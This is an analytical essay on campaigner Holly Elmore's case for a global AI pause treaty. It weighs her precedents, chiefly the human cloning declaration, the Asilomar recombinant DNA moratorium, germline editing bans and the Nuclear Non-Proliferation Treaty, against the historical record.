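# Holly Elmore's historical analogies for an AI pause: biotechnology and nuclear restraint

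## What Elmore claims and which precedents she cites

The American campaigner Holly Elmore is the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, a grassroots organisation that lobbies for an international treaty to halt the development of more capable artificial intelligence. She cites technologies that governments have already held back, chiefly human cloning and nuclear weapons, to answer the common objection that nobody can stop a technology once it becomes possible.

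She trained as an evolutionary biologist and earned her doctorate at Harvard. Before PauseAI US, she worked on wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities, according to *What's your p(Pause)?*, a London Futurists podcast episode with her. She had known the arguments about AI danger for years but began working on the subject only in spring 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause and polls found most Americans in favour. Her group began with protests outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco. By 2026 she had moved to Washington, and she told Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that the work now focused on getting constituents to meet their elected representatives. She put the chance of an AI disaster at 20 to 40 percent when she started, and had since raised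 her estimate to 50 or 60 percent.

Elmore defines a pause as a global, indefinite halt to the development of more capable frontier AI until it is safe to proceed. Frontier AI is the most capable general AI of the day, which takes very large amounts of computing power to train. In early 2024 she said the pause should cover models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but not safety research or general work on hardware and software. She declines to say what would end the pause, arguing that companies must give the public a reasonable guarantee of safety and that the public doesn't have to provide a checklist. She has spoken of waiting a century, and of never building superintelligence if nobody finds a safe way to do it. In her answers for *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, she says the treaty would last "until representative oversight can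 be put in place" and further development is safe. Most past moratoriums (agreed or imposed suspensions of an activity) have required much less.

A precedent can support an argument like this in three ways. It can be an existence proof, which shows that restraint is possible because it has happened before, and one genuine case is enough for that. It can be a template, which offers an institution to copy, if the case worked and resembles AI in the parts to be copied. It can also be a forecast, which gives a reason to think restraint is likely next time, but this requires counting the failures alongside the successes, and campaigners' lists rarely include the failures.

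### Victories of advocacy, September 2023

In her written case for a pause, from September 2023, Elmore took her precedents from social movements and did not mention cloning or nuclear treaties. She was asking whether public campaigning works at all, because most people who worried about AI preferred technical research and quiet influence. She credited Harriet Beecher Stowe, Frederick Douglass and John Brown with building the American will to abolish slavery, and the National Woman's Party with pressing President Woodrow Wilson and legislators into supporting votes for women. She also credited the temperance movement with winning the national prohibition of alcohol, and Mothers Against Drunk Drivers with bringing about the drinking age of 21. She conceded that causes are hard to prove in such cases, but argued that the stakes of AI are high enough, and its campaigners few enough, for advocacy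 to be worth trying even if it only tips the balance of larger forces.

These precedents show that organised citizens can move a government, but not that a technology can be restrained. All of them are American, whereas Elmore wrote that a pause has to be global to be a real solution. Prohibition is the closest to a ban on a product, and Americans repealed it after thirteen years.

In the same argument, Elmore also cited American environmental law, which is closer to what she wants than her other examples. It requires federal agencies to assess the likely effects of certain construction projects before construction begins, and she gave an average of 3.4 years per assessment. With some experts expecting catastrophic danger from AI within five years, she thought a delay that long would be a godsend. The law is a modest template because it slows an industry without stopping it, and a single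 country can adopt it alone.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, early 2024

Elmore makes the nuclear comparison in two long podcast interviews. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* is undated, but the host says it is 2024, and Elmore is still planning a protest at OpenAI. In that interview she defined her pause as indefinite, global and ideally established by a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits which states may have nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute published *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* on 29 February 2024, having recorded it a few days before the same protest. In it she called the NPT "the model that I am aspiring to", but said its enforcement might be too weak for AI.

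Here Elmore uses the treaty as a template. When the host asked how one would implement a pause, she described an arrangement in which member states of the United Nations agree on a limit and help to enforce it. She also said that the UN had done a good job on nuclear weapons, and her choice of template depends on that judgement. She did not claim that governments were likely to sign.

Elmore came closer to a forecast when she discussed "overhang". Critics of a pause worry that chips and better algorithms would pile up while training stops, and that capabilities would then leap ahead when it resumes. Elmore told the Future of Life Institute that Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, had looked for overhangs in other technologies and found hardly any. She used these past cases to infer what would probably happen with AI, but cautiously called them only "somewhat indicative". Her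 inference concerns the effects of a pause, not the odds of getting one.

### The radio exchange of 31 March 2026

Elmore is first recorded citing human cloning two years later, in *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), a broadcast by WXXI, a public radio station in Rochester, New York. The host, Evan Dawson, read out an email from a listener, Tim, who compared her to the horse-and-buggy industry in the age of the automobile. She denied that technological change, or at least its shape, is inevitable. People may well go on innovating, she said, but "why does that mean A.I.?"

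Bob then asked for a historical precedent for legislation coming before harm. He could not think of one, and suggested that Elmore might be trying something nobody had ever done.

Dawson raised the nuclear example before Elmore could answer. Ahead of the programme, he had tried to think of a technology that people had brought into use and then withdrawn for the good of humanity, and nuclear weapons were the closest he could find. Elmore's first example was that "there's a moratorium on human cloning", which she said was reached through diplomacy and which nobody had really pushed against. In her account, humanity had the technology and decided not to use it.

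Dawson asked whether nuclear weapons belonged in the same category. Judging by the order of the turns, Elmore hesitated because two bombs had exploded in war and she was not sure that this counted as restraint without harm. Dawson agreed that there had been harm, but said that for eighty years people had believed the next bomb might end the world. Elmore accepted that, and only then called the NPT and the other nuclear treaties "our inspiration" for a pause treaty.

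Bob and Dawson had asked for different things. Bob wanted an example of a law passed before the damage occurred, and cloning fits if Elmore's facts are right. Dawson wanted a technology withdrawn after use. Neither example quite fits his request, because human cloning was never in use and the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Elmore's claim about the nuclear case was narrower and easier to defend. Most of the people who feared nuclear war had never suffered a nuclear attack, but they acted because they could see what the weapons would do. This one case shows that people can respond to a danger before it reaches them. The word "inspiration" also keeps some of the template from 2024, but is looser than "model".

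Elmore's own example from 2023, environmental review, would arguably have served Bob better than either. It is a legal duty that applies before a project does any damage, and it is in force today. But it is an example of delay, and by 2026 she was asking for a stop.

She then relaxed Bob's premise that a pause must come before all harm, saying that AI is already doing harm. She put ChatGPT's death toll at 18, counting suicides and crimes it had encouraged, and spoke of 90,000 jobs lost to AI in a year. Such harms, she argued, give people a sense of how much worse things could get. If so, a pause would come after the first harms but before the largest, which makes the nuclear precedent a closer match than cloning.

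Late in the WXXI broadcast, Elmore cited one more precedent. When she was at school, some people feared that an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might create a black hole. The physicists took the worry seriously and, as she remembered it, got the probability down to about 10⁻²⁶. She would like that level of certainty about AI research. The collider did run, so the case is a model for a standard of proof but not much of a precedent for giving up a technology.

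### Precedents on other people's lists

Biotechnology has better-known episodes of restraint than cloning. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made in the laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms), and the following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules. Many countries also forbid germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that children can inherit. No first-hand statement by Elmore on either subject has been found. Matthew Barnett, who wrote in 2023 against an indefinite pause, cites both the 1974 moratorium and the germline bans to distinguish moratoriums that governments and scientists soon lifted from those that became permanent law.

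The campaigners' fullest list of precedents is in *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by PauseAI, which is a separate organisation from PauseAI US. It includes eight similar historical cases, but not Asilomar or germline editing.

| Agreement or body | What PauseAI credits it with |
|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | A ban on CFC production in 197 countries; emissions of ozone-depleting substances down more than 99% since 1986 |
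| Biological Weapons Convention | A ban on biological and toxin weapons, with 185 states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A ban on chemical weapons, with 193 states |
| Environmental Modification Convention | A ban on weather warfare, with 78 states |
| Outer Space Treaty | No weapons of mass destruction stationed in space, with 114 states |
| NPT and related agreements | Many countries dissuaded from weapons programmes; smaller arsenals since the 1990s |
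| International Atomic Energy Agency | 178 member states; a possible model for a body that evaluates the largest AI models |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) | Full or partial bans in 60 countries; no verified case of a cloned human being |

Elmore's precedents overlap with this list on the NPT, cloning and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Dawson brought up the agency on the radio, and Elmore accepted it as one possibility.

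Elmore credited diplomacy with a moratorium on human cloning, whereas PauseAI stresses that countries passed their bans without any formal agreement. It concludes that many separate national laws might be enough to keep other dangerous technologies from being developed. Elmore's account therefore supports a treaty, while PauseAI's supports going country by country. The latter fits poorly with PauseAI's own proposal (2024), which urges individual countries to act at once but argues that the pause has to be global because no country will risk its competitive advantage for long while others carry on. If separate national laws were enough for cloning, the likely reason is that no government thought it was losing a race to clone people.

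### The claim that AI is inevitable

Earlier in the broadcast, Dawson had played a clip of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, telling Fox News that "we can't stop the bus". Amodei said that if Anthropic stopped, the other American companies would continue, and that if all of them stopped, China would win. Elmore called this a form of destiny and "the most exculpating narrative".

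Elmore was partly attacking the general belief that people will build whatever they can build. A single counterexample defeats a claim of that kind, so an existence proof is most effective against it. But a case only counts as restraint if people were able to do the thing and had some reason to want it. Elmore asserted the ability in the case of cloning ("we definitely could do it") but did not discuss whether people had a reason to want it.

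In a 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Elmore had already described a "technology bucket error", the habit of treating technology as a single thing that is good by definition, while putting weapons in a separate category. Someone who judges technologies one at a time can refuse one without opposing progress in general. When the host worried that it was already too late because powerful models were freely available, she called this a defeated way of thinking. She said people concerned with AI safety had grown used to working without the powers of government and had not considered what changes once a state can outlaw something.

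The cloning precedent hardly addresses the rest of Amodei's argument, which is about rivals. Dawson quoted a blunter version from Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, who said he would be very much in favour of pausing AI completely if America had no adversaries. The nuclear treaties are more relevant here, since hostile states signed them. But Elmore's main reply about China concerned how the industry works, and it doesn't depend on either precedent. She argued that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, so they resemble a water-skier who keeps up with a motorboat only as long as it keeps pulling.

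In her recorded uses of cloning and the NPT, Elmore never predicts that a pause is likely. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a statement with more than 200 prominent signatories, goes further. It pairs the NPT with the UN cloning declaration and asserts that "humanity has consistently come together" when inaction would be catastrophic. That is a claim about frequency, which a list of successes cannot support. Aaron Scher is more careful in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty. He asks his audience to conclude from the nuclear, weapons and ozone agreements that such things "have been done before to some extent", and warns them not to think that a treaty on superintelligence would be normal or that anyone fully knows how to do it.

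Elmore made one prediction on the radio, and she offered no precedent for it. When a listener asked whether she was too pessimistic to have children, she said she wanted children because she planned to live, and "we're going to win".

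## The biotechnology cases: Asilomar, human cloning and germline editing

Human cloning, the example Elmore gave on the radio, is part of a history of restraint in biology that runs from the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 to today's arguments over germline editing. Elmore's pause would have to be global, indefinite and binding on people who would rather continue, and none of these cases was all three.

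### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues talked him out of it, as Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. By the summer of 1973 recombinant DNA had become so easy to make that scientists at a research conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

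The committee answered in July 1974 with a letter to scientific journals, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For a much larger class of experiments, which put animal genes into bacteria, the committee asked only for care. It set no end date for the pause, but asked scientists to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

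The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The committee's action is therefore a better example than cloning for answering Bob, the WXXI listener who doubted that anyone had ever acted before harm occurred. However, Bob asked about legislation, and the committee made a request.

The request had no legal force. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the listed experiments. Peterson also mentions a company that sold DNA-cutting enzymes with a notice that customers were not to use them for such work. Otherwise, the moratorium depended on scientists' word. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that it was "universally observed", and later histories repeat this. But both had helped to organise the events they described,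 and no inspectors visited laboratories, so it is safer to say that nobody has documented a breach. Cheating by a government would have been harder to spot. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that some of its delegates to the scientists' next meeting were involved in it.

That meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. Peterson counts 153 participants: 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Some scientists were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium would become a permanent ban. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists did not appear to take the danger seriously. Berg recalled that the argument changed when somebody suggested grading experiments by risk and setting precautions for each grade.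 Sydney Brenner, of Britain's Medical Research Council, proposed breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

That June, the organisers published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which described four levels of containment. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at work to working behind air locks and showering before leaving. Most research could resume on these terms. The exceptions were experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, experiments with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that might make something harmful.

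The general halt lasted seven months, and the evidence hardly changed during it. Berg and Singer concede that there were few data on which to base a defensible judgement when the conference let the work go ahead. The scientists considered their agreement on precautions enough to resume.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines required some experiments to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk group, Katja Grace reports that the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists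 had believed.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, explained that the guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH funding. The NIH could enforce them by withholding funds. Other federal agencies then adopted the guidelines, and most companies complied voluntarily. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but none passed. One of the proposals was for a total moratorium until a risk assessment was completed.

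From 1979 the NIH relaxed the rules in steps. In January 1980 it lowered the precautions for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted that strain altogether. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 to make all the rules voluntary, but the NIH kept them mandatory for the institutions it funded. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, scientists had done millions of these experiments without incident, and most of them were unregulated.

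The historians who criticise Asilomar object mainly to who made the decisions. In Cobb's account, the scientists chose to regulate themselves because they feared that the federal government would be harsher. They did not discuss biological weapons and said little about money, although a few weeks earlier Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually bred distrust. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, complain that it left the public no role except to defer to experts. They think the Future of Life Institute repeated the mistake in 2017, when it drew up AI principles at an invitation-only meeting, also at Asilomar. In their defence, Berg and Singer say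 they kept the agenda narrow on purpose, because time was short and uses such as human genetic engineering were still speculative.

This criticism barely weakens Elmore's argument, since she also objects to developers writing their own rules. The problem for her analogy is that the Asilomar moratorium was short. Grace asks whether the scientists could have stopped the field indefinitely if the experiments had looked too dangerous to do at all. She considers the short moratorium and the few banned experiments "probably not very informative" on this point, because a complete halt would have been a vastly greater sacrifice. She also doubts that a shared sense of moderate risk would have overcome the scientists' wish to get on with their work.

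The 1974 moratorium resembles Elmore's pause in that it was to end when a condition was met, not on a set date. But the people who wanted to do the experiments also judged whether the condition had been met, and they decided within a year that it had. Elmore would give that judgement to representatives of the public. This would remove one reason for a pause to end early, but the people who want to resume the work would still value it just as much.

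Opponents of a pause can add that the danger at Asilomar proved close to non-existent. Grace answers that a small chance of catastrophe may justify precautions even if the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. That seems right, but the episode can't show whether the precautions would have worked against a serious danger.

### Human cloning

Elmore's claim that diplomacy produced a moratorium on cloning is mostly wrong, because the diplomacy failed. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Governments agreed on banning that, but disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos for study or treatment without starting a pregnancy. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that the Bush administration pushed for a worldwide ban on both, while Britain and other countries wanted to allow the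 research. According to UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning*, governments settled for a declaration after failing to agree on a binding treaty.

The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The declaration is not binding, and it asks states to prohibit cloning only "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, which lets each government decide how much to forbid. China and Britain voted against it. Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning* quotes the British delegate as saying that the Assembly had missed its chance to ban reproductive cloning because some states would not let others permit research, and that the declaration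 would not change Britain's position.

Diplomats thus lost a binding ban on a practice everybody opposed because they tried to extend it to one that many countries wanted. An AI treaty could fail the same way, which is an argument for Elmore's exemptions for safety research and general work on hardware.

The bans with legal force are mostly national. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001, four years before it voted against the declaration. The main international exception is a Council of Europe protocol of 1998, which forbids cloning human beings in the countries that have ratified it. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither, again largely because of the quarrel over research. Some American states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintains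 that nobody may attempt cloning without its permission. Even by PauseAI's count, which includes partial bans, 60 countries have bans and more than a hundred have none.

Elmore's other claim, that humanity could clone people but chose not to, assumes an ability that is plausible but unproven. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that had produced Dolly the sheep. They transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. When they used cells from adult monkeys, as copying a living adult would require, two infants were born and both soon died. A Shanghai team reported in 2024 that a rhesus monkey cloned with a method that gave the embryo a healthier placenta had survived for more than two years. Scientists in Oregon had already taken stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

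A determined clinic could therefore probably produce a cloned baby, after many failed pregnancies and at serious risk to the child, but nobody has shown that any has done so. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced a birth in December 2002 but never supplied evidence. No agency looks for cloned children, and only a genetic comparison with the original person would identify one.

The restraint on human cloning is still an existence proof of a kind, since it has lasted more than twenty years and has no end date. But some of the restraint that Elmore attributes to a decision by humanity is due to the danger and difficulty of the procedure, and very little of it is due to diplomacy.

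### Germline editing

Scientists tried to agree on limits to germline editing soon after CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, made it feasible. Blue and Hogan describe a 2015 meeting of scientists, ethicists and lawyers that Berg helped to organise in the style of Asilomar. That December, an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed, but its statement carried no penalties.

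He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, ignored it. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. According to *Human Possibilities* (2026), a blog essay on embryo editing, people close to the field had heard rumours for some time, and nobody stopped him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a crime, from 2021, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

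No other scientist has publicly repeated He Jiankui's experiment. The consensus of 2015 did not prevent the first violation, but that violation led to a prison sentence and a stricter law. Elmore could fairly cite this as support for her view that people who worry about AI underrate what a state can do once it outlaws something. The case also shows the weakness of relying on punishment after the event, because one violation produced three edited children. Elmore fears that the first violation with AI could do so much damage that no later response would be possible.

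Scientists have since asked for moratoriums more than once. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, proposed that nations allow no clinical use of germline editing for perhaps five years, after which each could decide for itself under certain conditions. The proposal did not restrict laboratory research. In 2025 three professional bodies, including the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, called for a ten-year halt, which according to *Human Possibilities* also covered editing embryos. Neither call was binding, but Cobb notes that germline modification is illegal in most countries, and in the United States Congress has barred the FDA since late 2015 from considering any application for a trial.

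On 1 June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted a paper on editing disease-related genes in human embryos. The team used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands, and found far less of the chromosomal damage that had spoiled earlier attempts. Egli said the work was nowhere near ready for a clinic. The chief executive of the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called the work unfortunate and said it defied the moratorium. *Human Possibilities* says this statement was the only consequence, and concludes that a moratorium binds only people who are already careful.

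That conclusion is too sweeping. Egli's experiment went against the 2025 call, but it was laboratory research, which the 2019 proposal would have allowed and which laws against edited babies mostly do not cover. The limit on pregnancies is holding. However, each improvement in the laboratory makes crossing it more tempting, and the field is attracting investors. Preventive, an American company founded to find out whether embryo editing can be made safe, announced about $30 million in funding in October 2025, and a New York start-up, Manhattan Genomics, has similar ambitions.

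Patients can also travel to avoid a national ban. In three-person IVF, doctors combine a mother's genetic material with a donor's egg to avoid certain inherited diseases, and a daughter born this way can pass on the donor's contribution. The United States prohibits the procedure, but clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely, according to Emma McDonald Kennedy's (2026) summary of an investigation by the health news site STAT. This counts against PauseAI's inference from cloning that many separate national laws might be enough, since they may be enough only while few people want to go abroad for the product.

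### Weak demand, disgust and stigma

The main objection to the cloning and germline precedents is that countries gave up little by adopting these bans. Few people wanted a cloned or edited baby, and many found the idea repugnant. Parents who use IVF can already avoid passing on most single-gene diseases by screening their embryos and choosing an unaffected one. That is why Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley quoted in *Human Possibilities*, called editing embryos to treat disease a solution in search of a problem. Cloning has even fewer uses, and governments are not competing to do it. Frontier AI differs on all these points, as Amodei and Karp made plain in the remarks Dawson played and quoted.

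The recombinant DNA case only partly supports the objection. Many biologists badly wanted to do the suspended experiments, and they stopped anyway, so strong demand does not rule out a halt. But they started again within seven months, whereas the restraint on cloning has lasted for decades. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that demand affects how long a moratorium lasts more than whether one can begin.

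Elmore's side replies that campaigners can build for AI the stigma that cloning had from the start. In her interview with The Inside View, she discussed using large protests to create it. She told the Future of Life Institute that she avoids calling AI companies "labs" because the word makes them sound as if they are just doing research. She also argued that most people would find the risk unacceptable if they understood it as the companies' leaders do. If she is right, the revulsion is already latent and campaigners only have to bring it out.

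In biotechnology, genetically modified food best supports this reply. Companies and many farmers wanted it and scientists vouched for it, but campaigners turned much of the European public against it, and the European Union approved no new modified crops for several years from the late 1990s. Blue and Hogan report that scientists' assurances of safety could do little to calm the public. But the stigma never became global, and farmers in the Americas kept planting these crops on an enormous scale. A pause on AI that held only in Europe would fall far short of what Elmore asks for.

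Cloning supports the reply less, because nobody had to build the stigma against it. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within two weeks of the news about Dolly in 1997. Disgust and fear can also fade once a technology proves useful. Berg and Singer describe how the 1970s dread of runaway microbes disappeared as recombinant DNA experiments became routine enough for high schools. Like Elmore, Cobb rejects the idea that any technology is inevitable, but he thinks the time to restrict one is before large financial interests are involved. He believes it is already too late to do much about AI until the damage becomes overwhelming.

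On this evidence, the objection is stronger than the reply. Neither cloning nor germline editing is a case where campaigners turned the world against a technology that powerful buyers wanted, and they turned only some regions against genetically modified food. Germline editing could still become the example Elmore needs if it becomes safe enough to sell and the bans survive despite real demand. Urnov expects its real use to be what he calls "baby improvement", which might have many customers.

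## The nuclear case: treaties, inspections and their limits

Governments have wanted nuclear weapons far more than anyone has wanted to clone a human being, so the nuclear treaties are a harder and more relevant test of restraint than the biotechnology cases. Some countries abandoned weapons programmes they had already begun.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states. Under the treaty, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and the non-nuclear states promise not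 to build or acquire them.

In return, the non-nuclear states get civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. The treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help others develop it must do so. Every member agrees to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. A state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

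Each non-nuclear member must also accept inspections by the IAEA. The country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the records against what they find, install seals and cameras, and take samples. The inspections are meant to detect quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Members may not export such material, or the special equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear state unless inspections cover the material.

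Inspectors who audit declared material can miss a secret programme. Iraq ran one alongside its inspected sites until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries don't have to sign it.

### The 1963 ban on testing

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is closer in form to a pause on AI, because it forbids an activity and binds the leading powers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. Meanwhile the public grew alarmed about fallout, including radioactive strontium in children's teeth, so the kind of campaigning Elmore does contributed to the treaty.

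The three governments agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. All three kept to the ban, and fallout declined. But the Americans and the Soviets each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground, and kept improving their weapons. France and China didn't sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.

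The limit on atmospheric nuclear tests is encouraging for Elmore because rivals in an arms race gave up something they had been doing. But it was only a partial ban, and weapons development continued. A limit on large training runs could likewise fail to stop AI progress if developers found another way to make it.

A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, although most nuclear powers have voluntarily stopped testing. In 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing in 2020, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

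### The record up to December 2026

The NPT has been in force since 1970 and, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), has 191 member states. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty recognises five of these as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons without ever joining the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

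Other countries gave up nuclear weapons or programmes to build them. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs and joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan all dropped programmes at various stages. The NPT was only part of the reason. American pressure stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes, and Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty years after they had settled their rivalry.

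The disarmament promise has a poorer record. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads when the NPT opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. It now has about 12,000. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Flatoff and Kimball report that at that year's NPT conference, Russia was still offering to respect the old limits for one more year.

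That conference met in New York in April and May 2026 to review how members were keeping the treaty, and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews. The five nuclear-weapon states cooperated only in removing specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The treaty remains in force.

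The war on Iran has done more damage. Iran is a non-nuclear member, and in June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. Inspectors have had no access to key Iranian nuclear sites since then, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), and nuclear facilities were hit again in a second war that began on 28 February 2026. Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the board asked Iran to account for its near weapons-grade uranium. The agency estimates that Iran had about 440 kilograms of it when Israel first attacked. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, but China and Russia can veto any sanctions.

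The same month, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), citing Iran's Fars agency, reported that parliament was ready to pass an exit law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave. Iran would be the second country to withdraw, after North Korea.

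### Elmore's reading of the treaty

In her 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Elmore explained why she admired the NPT. As she described the treaty, the countries with nuclear weapons are responsible for enforcing it. They make sure that nobody new acquires the weapons and that the other nuclear states don't abuse the treaty, and they share the civilian benefits.

Elmore is right about the civilian benefits, although the duty to provide them falls on every member able to help. She is wrong about enforcement. The treaty makes the IAEA responsible for checking compliance. It doesn't give the five nuclear states a policing role, require them to accept inspections or set penalties. Under the IAEA's statute, its board reports a breach to the Security Council, where the same five states are permanent members with vetoes. Elmore's account is closer to practice than to law, since powerful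 states have done much of the enforcing when it suited them.

The mistake matters for her template. Nuclear-armed states have an interest in stopping others from getting nuclear weapons, which gives them a reason to enforce the NPT. An AI pause would most need to restrain the countries that lead in AI, and those countries would have to enforce it against themselves.

Elmore doubted that NPT-style enforcement would be strong enough for AI, because it would be much harder to know who was developing it. Better algorithms might make it necessary to monitor software as well as hardware, and even a treaty with simple rules might need an expert agency to enforce it. She also said that "we got off very lucky" in how little anyone had used nuclear weapons. If luck explains much of the peace since 1945, that peace is poor evidence that treaties work. Her concession does less to weaken the evidence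 from proliferation, because that record consists of separate decisions by dozens of governments.

She is flexible about what form the institution should take. Besides a body like the IAEA, she has proposed CERN as a model, describing it to WXXI as an international institution with the sole right to do a dangerous kind of research. But CERN has no such monopoly. Its member states fund it jointly, and it has no authority over other laboratories.

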